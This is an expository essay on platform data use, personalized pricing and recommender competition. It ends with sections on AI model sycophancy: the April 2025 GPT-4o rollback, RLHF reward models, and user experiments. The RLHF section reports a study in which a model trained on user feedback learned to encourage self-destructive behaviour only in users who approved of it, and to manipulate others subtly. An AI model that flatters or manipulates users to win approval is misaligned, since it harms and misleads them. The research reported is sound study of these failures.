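The platform can tell from data on similar customers which products will be glossy, and therefore which are certainly bad. In the model, customers' only mistake is overlooking that the platform knows this, so they learn nothing from what it chooses to offer. If the platform knew no more than they did, they would break even on average, because the price they paid would match a correct estimate of each product's worth. Any average gain or loss therefore comes from the platform's extra knowledge.

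An invented example, with time counted in whole months, shows when the platform uses that knowledge against the customer. Two face creams are each worth $60 a month if they work and nothing if they don't. The customer thinks each has a 50% chance of working and knows that half of all useless creams are glossy. They can recognize a plain useless cream after one month, but a glossy one takes longer because it makes their skin shine.

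Either cream sells for $30 in the first month. If nothing has gone wrong by then, the customer can rule out a useless cream that isn't glossy, so the chance that theirs works rises to two-thirds and the price rises to $40. The platform knows that cream A is glossy, and therefore useless, and that cream B isn't glossy, which gives it a two-thirds chance of working. If the customer discovers that one cream is useless, the platform offers the other. The table gives averages over a year.

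| How long the gloss lasts | Cream offered first | Platform's revenue | Value to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a year | A (glossy) | $470 | $0 |
| More than a year | B (not glossy) | $467 | $480 |
| Two months | A (glossy) | $447 | $400 |
| Two months | B (not glossy) | $480 | $480 |

If the gloss outlasts the year, A is sure to sell at $40 from the second month on. B might fail after one month, and the platform would then have to start again with A at $30. The platform therefore offers A. If the gloss lasts only two months, sales in the third month show that a cream is good, and its price rises to $60. Only B can reach that price, so the platform offers B.

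With long-lasting gloss, the platform makes $3 more by offering A, and the customer loses $480 worth of working cream. In the terms of the lamp example, the $480 is the cost of a worse match and the $3 is a transfer. The difference is so large partly because the platform would have earned nearly as much from B, but it shows that a platform can do a lot of harm for very little profit.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's extra knowledge always raises its profit. Customers also gain if gloss fades quickly enough, because the platform steers them away from bad products. If gloss lasts long enough, customers lose more than the platform gains. The platform may then offer a glossy product even when the customer initially rates it below the alternative, because the product's price will keep rising.

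Adding products can make the problem worse, because the platform is more likely to find one that will fool the customer. Each cream in the example had a one-in-four chance of being glossy before the platform looked at its data. The chance that at least one is glossy is 44% with two creams and 94% with ten. The proof assumes that gloss is long-lasting, that customers think about equally well of all the products, and that the selection is already reasonably large.

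Customers who understood what the platform knew could protect themselves, but they could also lose helpful guidance. In the 2023 working-paper version of *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu and colleagues describe one possible outcome in which customers treat any unexpected offer as a trick. The platform then can't use its knowledge at all, even to steer them away from a bad product.

The model doesn't include an estimate of how many real products are glossy or how long the gloss lasts. Data on returns and repeat purchases, like Wayfair's, would reveal gloss that wears off within weeks. But customers who never notice the gloss keep buying the product, so these data would not distinguish the most harmful kind of gloss from satisfaction.

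### Good matches and weak sellers

A platform can also gain from its knowledge without misleading anyone. *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2024) assumes that a platform knows better than its shoppers how much they would value each seller's products. The platform shows each shopper one sponsored offer. Sellers pay a fixed advertising budget and leave the targeting to the platform. According to estimates the paper cites, this arrangement generates over 80% of digital advertising.

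The platform earns the most by showing each shopper an advertisement from the seller they would value most, with a product of the quality that suits them best. Shoppers know that the platform makes no bad matches, and looking elsewhere takes effort, so they consider only the advertised seller.

This gives the platform power over sellers. If a seller refuses to pay, the platform shows that seller's best customers another brand, and they assume it suits them better. The platform can therefore demand almost everything sellers earn there, even if it knows only slightly more than shoppers do about their tastes. If shoppers already knew their own tastes, they would see the same products at the same prices, but sellers would pay the platform less. The platform's extra income therefore comes from sellers and costs shoppers nothing.

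Shoppers can also lose through what sellers offer on their own websites. Bergemann and Bonatti explain this with a single seller. Suppose the seller makes laptops, and half the buyers are casual and half are keen. Each unit of quality is worth $200 to a casual buyer and $300 to a keen one, and a laptop of quality $q$ costs $50q^2$ to make. The best laptop for a casual buyer has a quality of 2 and creates $200 of value above cost. The best one for a keen buyer has a quality of 3 and creates $450.

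On its own website, the seller can't tell casual buyers from keen ones. It sells a basic laptop of quality 1 for $200, the most a casual buyer would pay. A keen buyer values the same laptop at $300, so buying it would leave them $100 better off. The better laptop is worth $900 to a keen buyer, but the seller can charge only $800 for it, because at a higher price they would choose the basic one.

The platform can tell who is keen, so the seller can show those people only the better laptop. But they can still visit the seller's website, so the seller has to set a price that leaves them $100 better off on the platform too. The more people use the platform, the more the seller gains by making the basic laptop on its website worse. If a share $\lambda$ of buyers use the platform, the seller sets the quality of the basic laptop at $2 - 1/(1-\lambda)$, or stops selling it if that number is zero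 or less.

| Buyers using the platform | Quality of the basic laptop on the website | What a keen buyer saves | Average value created per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $100 | $300 |
| 25% | 0.67 | $67 | $292 |
| 50% | Not sold | $0 | $275 |
| All | Not sold | $0 | $325 |

When half of buyers use the platform, that half gets the right laptop. But keen buyers lose their $100 everywhere, and casual buyers can't get a laptop on the website because the basic model isn't sold there. The keen buyers' loss is a transfer, while the lack of a basic laptop makes the matching worse. When everyone uses the platform, the matches are perfect, but buyers get none of the value.

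In the full model, which has several sellers, each shopper prefers to use the platform given the prices sellers have set, but shoppers as a group may be worse off than they would be without it. Being able to shop elsewhere protects them only as long as sellers keep that option attractive, and the platform's growth gives sellers a reason not to.

Bergemann and Bonatti consider two changes that would help shoppers. The platform could show every seller's website prices alongside the sponsored offer, which would make sellers compete and pay the platform less. Or it could tell sellers only how a shopper ranks the brands, not how much the shopper would pay. Under some conditions on how buyers' values vary, shoppers then keep more of the value, although the products on the platform suit them slightly less well. Shoppers can benefit from a somewhat worse match when better data would mostly help sellers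 and the platform charge them more.

### A price for each customer

In Bergemann and Bonatti's model, the platform steers people toward expensive products instead of personalizing prices, which they describe as rare. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested real personalized prices in 2015 at ZipRecruiter, a website that matches job seekers with employers. The customers were small employers, most of whom paid $99 a month.

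In the first experiment, 7,867 employers who reached the payment page saw a randomly chosen monthly price between $19 and $399. The share who subscribed was 36% at $19 and 11% at $399. The researchers used these decisions to model how an employer's response to price varied with what it had told the website about itself, such as its location, the kind of job and the benefits it offered. Serving an additional customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so the extra revenue was nearly all profit.

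The table shows what the model predicted for each way of setting prices. Both dollar averages include employers who didn't subscribe.

| Pricing | Monthly price | Revenue per employer | Consumer surplus per employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $327 | $39 | $95 |
| Personalized | $126 to $6,292 | $47 | $71 |
| Personalized, with a cap | $126 to $499 | $42 | $93 |

Personalized prices raised predicted profit by 19% over the best single price, $327, and by 86% over the old price of $99. Although 63% of employers would have paid less than $327, total consumer surplus fell by 25% because the employers most willing to pay lost more than the others gained.

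Without a price cap, personalization cost employers about $24 each on average and gained ZipRecruiter only about $8, so it reduced total value as well as transferring some to the company. With the cap that ZipRecruiter's managers wanted, employers lost about $2 and the company gained about $3, so personalization was mostly a transfer and created a little value. The uncapped figures are less certain because nobody in the experiment saw a price above $399, so employers' responses to higher prices had to be extrapolated.

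A second experiment tested the capped prices on new employers. Revenue was $41.59 per employer with personalized prices, compared with $37.79 at a single price of $249 and $22.57 at $99. The results closely matched the model's predictions, although the revenue gain over the single $249 price was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069).

Whether personalized pricing benefits most customers depends on the single price they would otherwise have paid. CCIA, a technology industry association that cites the experiment, argues that personalized prices work mostly as discounts for price-sensitive customers, who often have lower incomes. The 63% figure supports this if the alternative is $327. But ZipRecruiter chose $249 as its new single price and kept it for years. The median personalized price was $277, so fewer than half of employers would have paid less than $249. By the model's estimate,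 the capped personalized prices gave employers 11% less surplus than a single price of $249. Under personalized pricing, every employer in the first experiment would have paid more than the original $99.

Dubé and Misra use $327 as their baseline because they expect a company to find its most profitable price eventually. That is reasonable for a mature company, but data can also help a company find it. Much of what ZipRecruiter's customers stood to lose came from the company discovering that it had been charging too little, which doesn't require personalized prices.

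The lower prices went mainly to smaller employers and those offering fewer benefits. Someone more concerned about customers who get little from the service might therefore prefer personalized prices to a single price of $327, even though customers' total surplus is lower. Restricting the data a company can use doesn't reliably help customers. When Dubé and Misra simulated bans on using particular answers, customers always got less surplus than at $327, and some of the bans left them worse off than unrestricted personalization did.

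ZipRecruiter's customers had little reason to disguise what they wanted, because the website used the same answers to set their prices and to find them applicants. An employer that lied about its vacancy would have received less suitable résumés. Most customers also wouldn't have known that prices varied. Shoppers would have more reason to disguise their preferences if a supermarket set prices from purchase histories, but they would have to keep buying brands they like less to look price-sensitive. This would also make the data less useful for recommendations.

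Dubé and Misra mention an earlier estimate that using demographic data to personalize Netflix's prices would raise its profit by only 0.8%, so ZipRecruiter's gain may be unusually large. Businesses that buy recruiting services probably differ more in what they will pay than households choosing a streaming service do.

### Personalized prices today

Personalized pricing seems to have spread since the ZipRecruiter experiment. Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) reports that online shoppers are increasingly unlikely to see the same price as everyone else, and that New York City's council moved in November 2026 to ban prices based on personal data. The Week's *Retail* (2026) describes companies that use personal and demographic data to adjust prices, which may make some people pay more.

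The spread of the practice is hard to measure, partly because people disagree about what counts. Nordqvist (2026), in *Customer data is moving deeper into pricing decisions*, notes that no definition is generally accepted, and that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, uses "surveillance pricing" for targeted offers as well as targeted prices. A coupon sent only to hesitant shoppers would count under the commission's definition, even if nobody paid more than the listed price.

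Comparing what two shoppers pay also can't show whether customers lose overall. If one is charged $40 and the other $50, the company might otherwise have charged everyone $42 or $49, and an outsider can't observe which. Researchers would need an experiment like ZipRecruiter's, and a company has little reason to publish one that makes its pricing look bad.

A shopper who knows that a price is personalized still doesn't know what anyone else would pay. In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing*, the Center for American Progress wants the commission to go beyond disclosure and limit how businesses use personal data. The ZipRecruiter simulations suggest that the wrong limits could leave customers worse off.

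### Whether customers can take their business elsewhere

People who never notice that a product is bad have no reason to leave, so the fear of losing customers does little to stop platforms from offering products whose superficial appeal keeps hiding their flaws. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022), in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, find that competition has limits even when users know exactly how good each service is.

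In the model, two platforms each choose a learning algorithm, and then each user picks a platform. The algorithms try out options and improve their recommendations based on users' reactions. Each platform tries to attract as many users as possible. A user's benefit depends on the algorithm and on how many other people supply it with data.

With only one user, competition gives that user the best algorithm, because if either platform chose a worse one, the other could win the user by offering the best. With many users, a platform can keep everyone even if its algorithm is worse. Suppose a good algorithm gives each person a benefit of 60 if it learns from them alone and 90 if it learns from everyone, while a poor algorithm gives 40 and 65. If everyone is on the platform with the poor algorithm, each person gets 65. Anyone who switched alone would get 60, so nobody switches, even though everyone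 would get 90 if they all switched together.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, because users can leave, they always get at least what the best algorithm could give someone using it alone, which is 60 here. If the poor algorithm gave only 55 with everyone's data, people would leave one by one. But competition may not give users more than 60, and any level between 60 and 90 is possible. A platform that enters the market first can settle near the bottom of this range, because any newcomer has to start without its data.

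Users lose 25 with the poor algorithm because its matches are worse. The model leaves out prices and advertising, but a platform with the good algorithm could use the same advantage to take value from its users. It could provide a service worth 90 to each user and show advertisements that take away 25 of that through annoyance and wasted time, and still no user would gain by being the only one to leave. The platform would gain part of what the users lost.

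Making platforms share their data would remove this advantage, but they would then experiment too little. To learn, a platform has to send some people to options that may turn out badly. Suppose trying an unknown restaurant costs one diner $5 in expected enjoyment and gives each of 100 users information worth 20 cents. The trial is worth $20 to the group, but each diner would rather use a platform that sends them to a familiar restaurant and learns from other people's trials. When both platforms use the same data, they have to cater to this preference.

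Jagadeesan and colleagues work this out for a choice between a safe option and a risky one. In this case, sharing data leaves users better off than the worst outcome with separate data but worse off than the best, so whether it would help in practice depends on how badly the existing platform serves people. The model also assumes that each user chooses one platform and stays with it. People who can use two services at once give up less by trying a newcomer, so competition may work better than the model implies where using both is easy.

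Competition over personalized prices has another weakness, which doesn't depend on who has the most data. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) proves that consumers do worse the more often two competing firms' pricing algorithms agree. Suppose a shopper would pay $50, and each of two shops has a 20% chance of underestimating this and offering $30. If the shops make their mistakes independently, the shopper has a 36% chance of getting at least one low offer. If they make the same mistakes because they use the same software and data, the chance is only 20%. The predictions are equally accurate in both cases, but a second low offer doesn't help a shopper who already has one.

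## ChatGPT: training an assistant on users' approval

Feeds and shops choose among existing items, but an AI assistant writes its own answers, so training it to please people may produce one that writes whatever pleases them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, agreed with them too readily and endorsed what they wanted to do. Users in a trial had liked the new version, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

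### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained such updates. OpenAI started with a model that had already learned to produce text and trained it on examples of ideal answers. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combined several "reward signals", such as whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. OpenAI had to decide how much each signal counted, just as a feed's designers decide how much a reply counts.

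The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As with likes and replies in a feed, changing the weights on the signals can put a flattering answer ahead of a frank one even if each signal's scores for the two answers stay the same. OpenAI thinks the thumbs data probably contributed to the sycophancy, but it did not publish a test with only that signal removed, so outsiders cannot tell how much it contributed.

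Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on stored sets of test questions, with generally good results. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

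The trial was a poor check on this particular update. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups to see whether the training had worked, so a model that had learned to flatter users would pass the trial.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

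### From comparisons to a score

Much approval data comes from paid raters who see two answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which is software that gives any answer a score $r$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual method. It relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which says that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

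$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. Suppose people ask for an opinion on their business plans, and 60% of raters prefer an encouraging review to a critical one. The formula gives 60% when the encouraging review scores 0.41 points higher. It uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 points to both would not change the result.

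The developer then trains the assistant to score well, with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as. In the ideal case, the trained assistant gives an answer $y$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving that answer and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes for a high score. If the two reviews are the only possible answers and the starting model writes the encouraging one 20% of the time, the trained assistant writes it 27% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 65% when $\beta$ is 5, and 94% when $\beta$ is 10. The raters were fairly evenly split and the reward model predicted their choices perfectly, yet the assistant ends up encouraging almost everyone.

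*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a similar explanation for sycophancy after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this account, comparisons that favor agreement bias the score, and training on that score makes the assistant agree more than it did before. The paper proposes a version of training that stops agreement with the user's position from increasing and otherwise stays as close as possible to the usual result. This limit could also keep an assistant from agreeing more often when its users are right.

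Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't fit the formula directly, because a user rates one answer without seeing an alternative. OpenAI did not explain in either account how it turned these ratings into a score.

### One score for many users

The 40% of raters who preferred the critical review may have wanted something different from the other 60%. A single Bradley–Terry score assumes that all raters share the same taste and sometimes choose inconsistently. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person with this shared taste a "mythical user". They ask how much worse off real users are, on average, when a developer trains an assistant to please the mythical user.

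Pooling loses much of the information about how strongly people care. Suppose 60% of users are daydreaming about a business, and the encouraging review is worth 2 units more to them than the critical one. The other 40% are about to invest their savings, and the critical review is worth 8 units more to them. If each person's choices follow the formula, the daydreamers pick the encouraging review 88% of the time and the investors almost never do. The encouraging review wins 53% of comparisons overall, so it gets the higher score. But the average user would be 2 units better off with the critical one (0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 2). The investors care four times as much, but the most they can do to show it is choose the critical review every time.

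Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person supplies only one comparison, no training method can rule out a loss of this kind. When people choose very consistently, the standard method's worst case is at least about twice as bad as that of the best alternative, which uses the head-to-head results directly instead of first turning them into scores. These are worst-case results, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate the loss for any real assistant.

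With more than two answers, the pooled score can also rank an answer first even when most people prefer another. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the formula ranks answers by how often each beats a randomly chosen rival, a voting rule known as the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people choosing among three colors. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. If each person compares every pair of colors, red wins 7 comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so red comes first although three of the five people prefer blue.

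Red is a defensible compromise because it is nobody's last choice. But blue would win if green were not on the list, which is harder to defend. In practice, the list is whatever answers the model happened to write, and it may include a dozen slightly different versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues warn that such near-copies can change the scores. They also mention an old criticism that the Borda count favors bland options over ones that some people love and others hate.

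Developers can at least find out where people disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proposes predicting a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign of "hidden context", something that affected the raters' judgment but wasn't in the reward model's input. In the example, this would be whether the user is about to invest. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers instead reduce each set of votes to the majority's choice before training, which makes a 60–40 split look unanimous. After the withdrawal, OpenAI conceded that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

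### Liking an answer and being helped by it

Even a score fitted to one person would record only which answers that person likes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people like answers that make them behave worse toward others. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum readers had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

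In the main experiment, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight turns. The researchers had set up the model to either endorse or disapprove of what the person had done. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Effect of the endorsing model, in points |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −0.49 |
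| Rating of the answers' quality | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.61 |

So people preferred the model that made them less willing to repair the relationship. A developer who trained an assistant on their ratings would make it more like that model.

It is less clear whether the endorsing model harmed these participants, because nobody knew who had been right in their conflicts. Participants who had done nothing wrong may have benefited from being told so. Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The effects were in the same direction and larger, which is stronger evidence of harm, but only in imagined conflicts. None of the experiments included a neutral model or a group without AI, so they can't show whether people would have judged better on their own.

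*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people without AI, and its results are more reassuring. The 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. They said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI model about the decision or made it straight away. The model was sycophantic, since 62% of its arguments supported the person's leaning.

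The chat brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on problems with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chat to move people further apart, as it should have if people took such advice at face value. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to be agreeable and allow for it, much as an employer discounts the praise in a reference letter but still learns something from it. When the chatbot was instructed to be more sycophantic, 77% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning, and its advice no longer brought people measurably closer together.

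Participants found this second version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues' result. But they compared endorsement with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an assistant that already agrees a lot with one that agrees even more. People may like agreement up to about the amount that assistants already provide.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found the same pattern when 200 people discussed political topics with one of four versions of an OpenAI model. On a five-point scale, people were 0.64 points less satisfied with a version told to put accuracy before agreement than with the ordinary version. They did not rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accurate version ended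 with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%.

The ratings and the accuracy scores come from different tasks, so they don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The accurate version may also have sounded colder. The version people liked less didn't always help them more. When another 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

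### What a thumbs-up leaves out

People can mark down a misleading answer only if they notice that it misled them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports a small experiment in which beginners worked on machine-learning problems with a more or a less sycophantic chatbot. Most did not notice the sycophancy. The less sycophantic chatbot disputed one participant's mistaken theory, but the participant kept believing it and rated the chatbot as unreliable.

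Data from real users show a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed over 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. It used software to find conversations that could leave people with less control over their own lives, for example because Claude confirmed a doubtful belief or made a personal decision for them. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

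In a few cases, users had already acted on the advice or adopted the belief. Those who had sent messages Claude drafted often said they regretted it and gave ratings well below average, but those who had adopted a false belief gave ratings above average. A thumbs-up is therefore little evidence against a harm the user hasn't discovered yet. The comparison is only suggestive, since people choose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

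### Users the model can recognize

A pooled score gives little weight to an unusual user. But if a conversation reveals the kind of user, a model can learn to please each kind differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when some users reward harmful answers. The researchers trained a model on feedback from users simulated by other AI models.

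In one setting, the simulated users described personal problems, and only 2% of them would approve of an assistant that encouraged self-destructive behavior. The model learned to encourage it in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging it in everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%, but by telling the two groups apart, the model could get approval from both.

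This kind of failure is hard to see in averages, because nearly all conversations look fine. Standard tests for sycophancy often missed it too. Williams and colleagues tried using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler ways to manipulate people.

The users were simulated, and the researchers decided how they would respond, so the experiment doesn't show how common such users are. It does suggest that feedback from users is riskier than feedback from paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the raters. ChatGPT can have a lot of information about a user, especially if its memory includes earlier conversations. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general effect.

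### What approval gets right

Approval data can make assistants more useful. Even after the withdrawal, OpenAI defended the thumbs signal because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. People also find it much easier to recognize a good answer than to write rules for producing one. Halpern and colleagues consider training on human feedback successful for tasks on which raters largely agree. It probably works best when users can check an answer before rating it, which they can do with code by running it, but not with advice about whether to leave their partner.

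Some people also want the warmth. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who valued its validation as a form of emotional support they could easily get, along with others who complained that it never challenged anyone. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users asked for the older model back, and the company restored it for paying customers. (This was not the version it had withdrawn in April.)

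*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, but they were more likely to say that it understood them best. A lonely person who wants to feel understood, and knows that this is what they are getting, isn't making a mistake, but their thumbs-up looks the same as one from someone who was flattered into a bad investment.

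Developers may be able to make an assistant both warm and honest, so that it is kind to users without telling them they are right. In one of their experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the answer sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. People's belief that they were in the right and their willingness to make amends depended on whether the answer endorsed their behavior. The tone made no significant difference to either.

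### Measuring and limiting sycophancy

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block the launch of a model that behaved badly, even if users in a trial liked it. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let people choose among several personalities.

Tests published in late 2026 suggest that sycophancy remains common but isn't getting worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. On average, the models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary model in their experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Companies could make their assistants more agreeable, but they don't appear to be doing so.

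Naveed and Fain measured several kinds of sycophancy in GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model that predates GPT-6. The table compares the ordinary version with a version told to put accuracy first.

| Test | Ordinary | Accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user's stated view on research questions (50% would be neutral) | 72% | 55% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a situation without question | 50% | 20% |
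| Told both sides of the same conflict that they were not in the wrong | 25% | 19% |
| Judged work more favorably once the user said they liked it | 95% | 65% |

Simple instructions reduced every kind of sycophancy, though by very different amounts. Relying on a single test could also mislead a developer. The most sycophantic version was by far the quickest to abandon a correct answer under pressure, but it was slightly less swayed than the ordinary version when users said they liked a piece of work (90% against 95%).

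Developers can also limit sycophancy through the reward model. *Who's in Charge?* tested a reward model of the kind used to train Claude, which rewards honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Claude wrote up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt it into taking over a user's judgment, and the reward model picked the best. Its picks were about as likely to take over the user's judgment as answers chosen at random. The reward model did not favor such conversations, as users did in their thumbs ratings, but it did not discourage them either.

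## What users can do: changed behavior, settings and law

People who think a feed's predictions about them are wrong can try to correct them. They can change their behavior, which the software learns from, or change the feed's settings, some of which European law now requires companies to offer. The result depends on how the software uses these changes, and users usually have to guess how it does.

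### Liking songs for the algorithm's sake

Most recommender systems treat a like as a reaction to a song and ignore the possibility that the user is trying to influence later recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player picked songs at random, so people's actions did not affect which songs it chose next.

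The groups differed only in the instructions they received. At the start, half the participants read that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs at the end. The other half read that the study was about what the general population likes. Everyone was supposed to treat the first session like a visit to Spotify. Before the second session, one group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another that it would give more weight to listening time, and a third got no new information.

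People who believed that likes and dislikes counted most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who believed that listening time counted most. (The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages give 1.8.) The group given no new information fell about halfway between. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have listened less in order to give the software more information about their tastes.

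Such behavior can mislead a platform about what people like. Suppose a listener would get 5 units of enjoyment from hearing a novelty song to the end, and 2 from skipping to the next song. They believe finishing it will bring another novelty song tomorrow, worth 1, instead of something worth 6. Finishing the song gains them 3 today but loses them 5 tomorrow, so they skip it, and the platform records a dislike of a song they like. Unlike the owner of the smart pantry, this listener has no self-control problem. If the company stopped learning from skips, they would play the same song to the end, and their taste would appear to have changed.

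A company that tests a new algorithm can misread the results for the same reason. Cen and colleagues point out that likes could rise because people prefer the new recommendations, or because they dislike them and are clicking "like" more often to change what the algorithm shows them.

Some strategic behavior makes people's wishes clearer, though. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Another clicks "like" on things they don't enjoy on YouTube, and leaves videos playing in an empty room, to keep the software from pigeonholing them. The signals are false in both cases, but a platform that learned from them would help the first person and frustrate the second.

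### Strategy or compliance

The participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who read about listening time used likes less, although their instructions didn't mention likes. People who expected recommendations also clicked more on the player's other controls, such as pause, which no instruction mentioned. Participants under 35 responded to expecting recommendations mainly by skipping quickly, and older ones mainly by using likes and dislikes. This difference is hard to explain if everyone was following the same cue.

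These replies rule out only the simplest kind of compliance with the researchers' wishes. Participants who read that the software uses listening time can reasonably conclude that likes are less useful to the researchers. Those who expected recommendations had also read that the study was testing an algorithm, which gave them a reason to provide plenty of data even if they didn't care about the songs it would suggest.

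If people adapt strategically to get better recommendations, the description of the algorithm should matter most to those who expect recommendations. There was no strong evidence that it did, which Cen and colleagues call surprising. People who expected no recommendations may have been following habits from Spotify, or they may have been glad to help once they knew what was helpful. The experiment is good evidence that people's behavior depends on what they believe about an algorithm, but weaker evidence that they are planning ahead.

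It is also unclear how common this is outside the laboratory. When participants were asked whether they ever "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them, about 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. The 47% is a rough figure, because ChatGPT sorted the answers ten times and its results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points around that average. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), by contrast, predicts that users will mostly pick what they like best. Both could be right, since a person who occasionally steers an algorithm may still make most of their clicks without thinking about it.

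The distortion may be largest in the data that platforms rely on most, which comes from frequent users. People who used music services more than once a week gave 4.7 extra likes and dislikes when they expected recommendations, compared with 1.5 for people who used them less often.

### Who has to do the steering

People with unusual tastes have more to correct in their recommendations. Cen and colleagues mention a model by Haupt and colleagues in which users exaggerate how their tastes differ from other people's, with particular consequences for minorities. The furniture shop with 80 lovers of modern chairs and 20 lovers of antique ones illustrates why. When the shop is unsure about someone, it shows them modern chairs, so people who love modern chairs can click on whatever they like. An antique lover who also likes a few modern lamps may have to avoid clicking on them, because a click could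 lead the shop to group them with the majority. To get good recommendations, they give up things they would have enjoyed, and the shop records their tastes as narrower than they are.

The majority could do some of this work for the minority. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a recommender that is allowed a certain amount of error in describing people's ratings, so it may ignore minority tastes if the error stays within that limit. Suppose fans of modern chairs rate modern chairs 1 and antique chairs 0, fans of antique chairs do the reverse, and the software uses the simplest description with a total squared error below 25. Ignoring the antique fans' ratings produces an error of 20, so the software does this and recommends what is popular.

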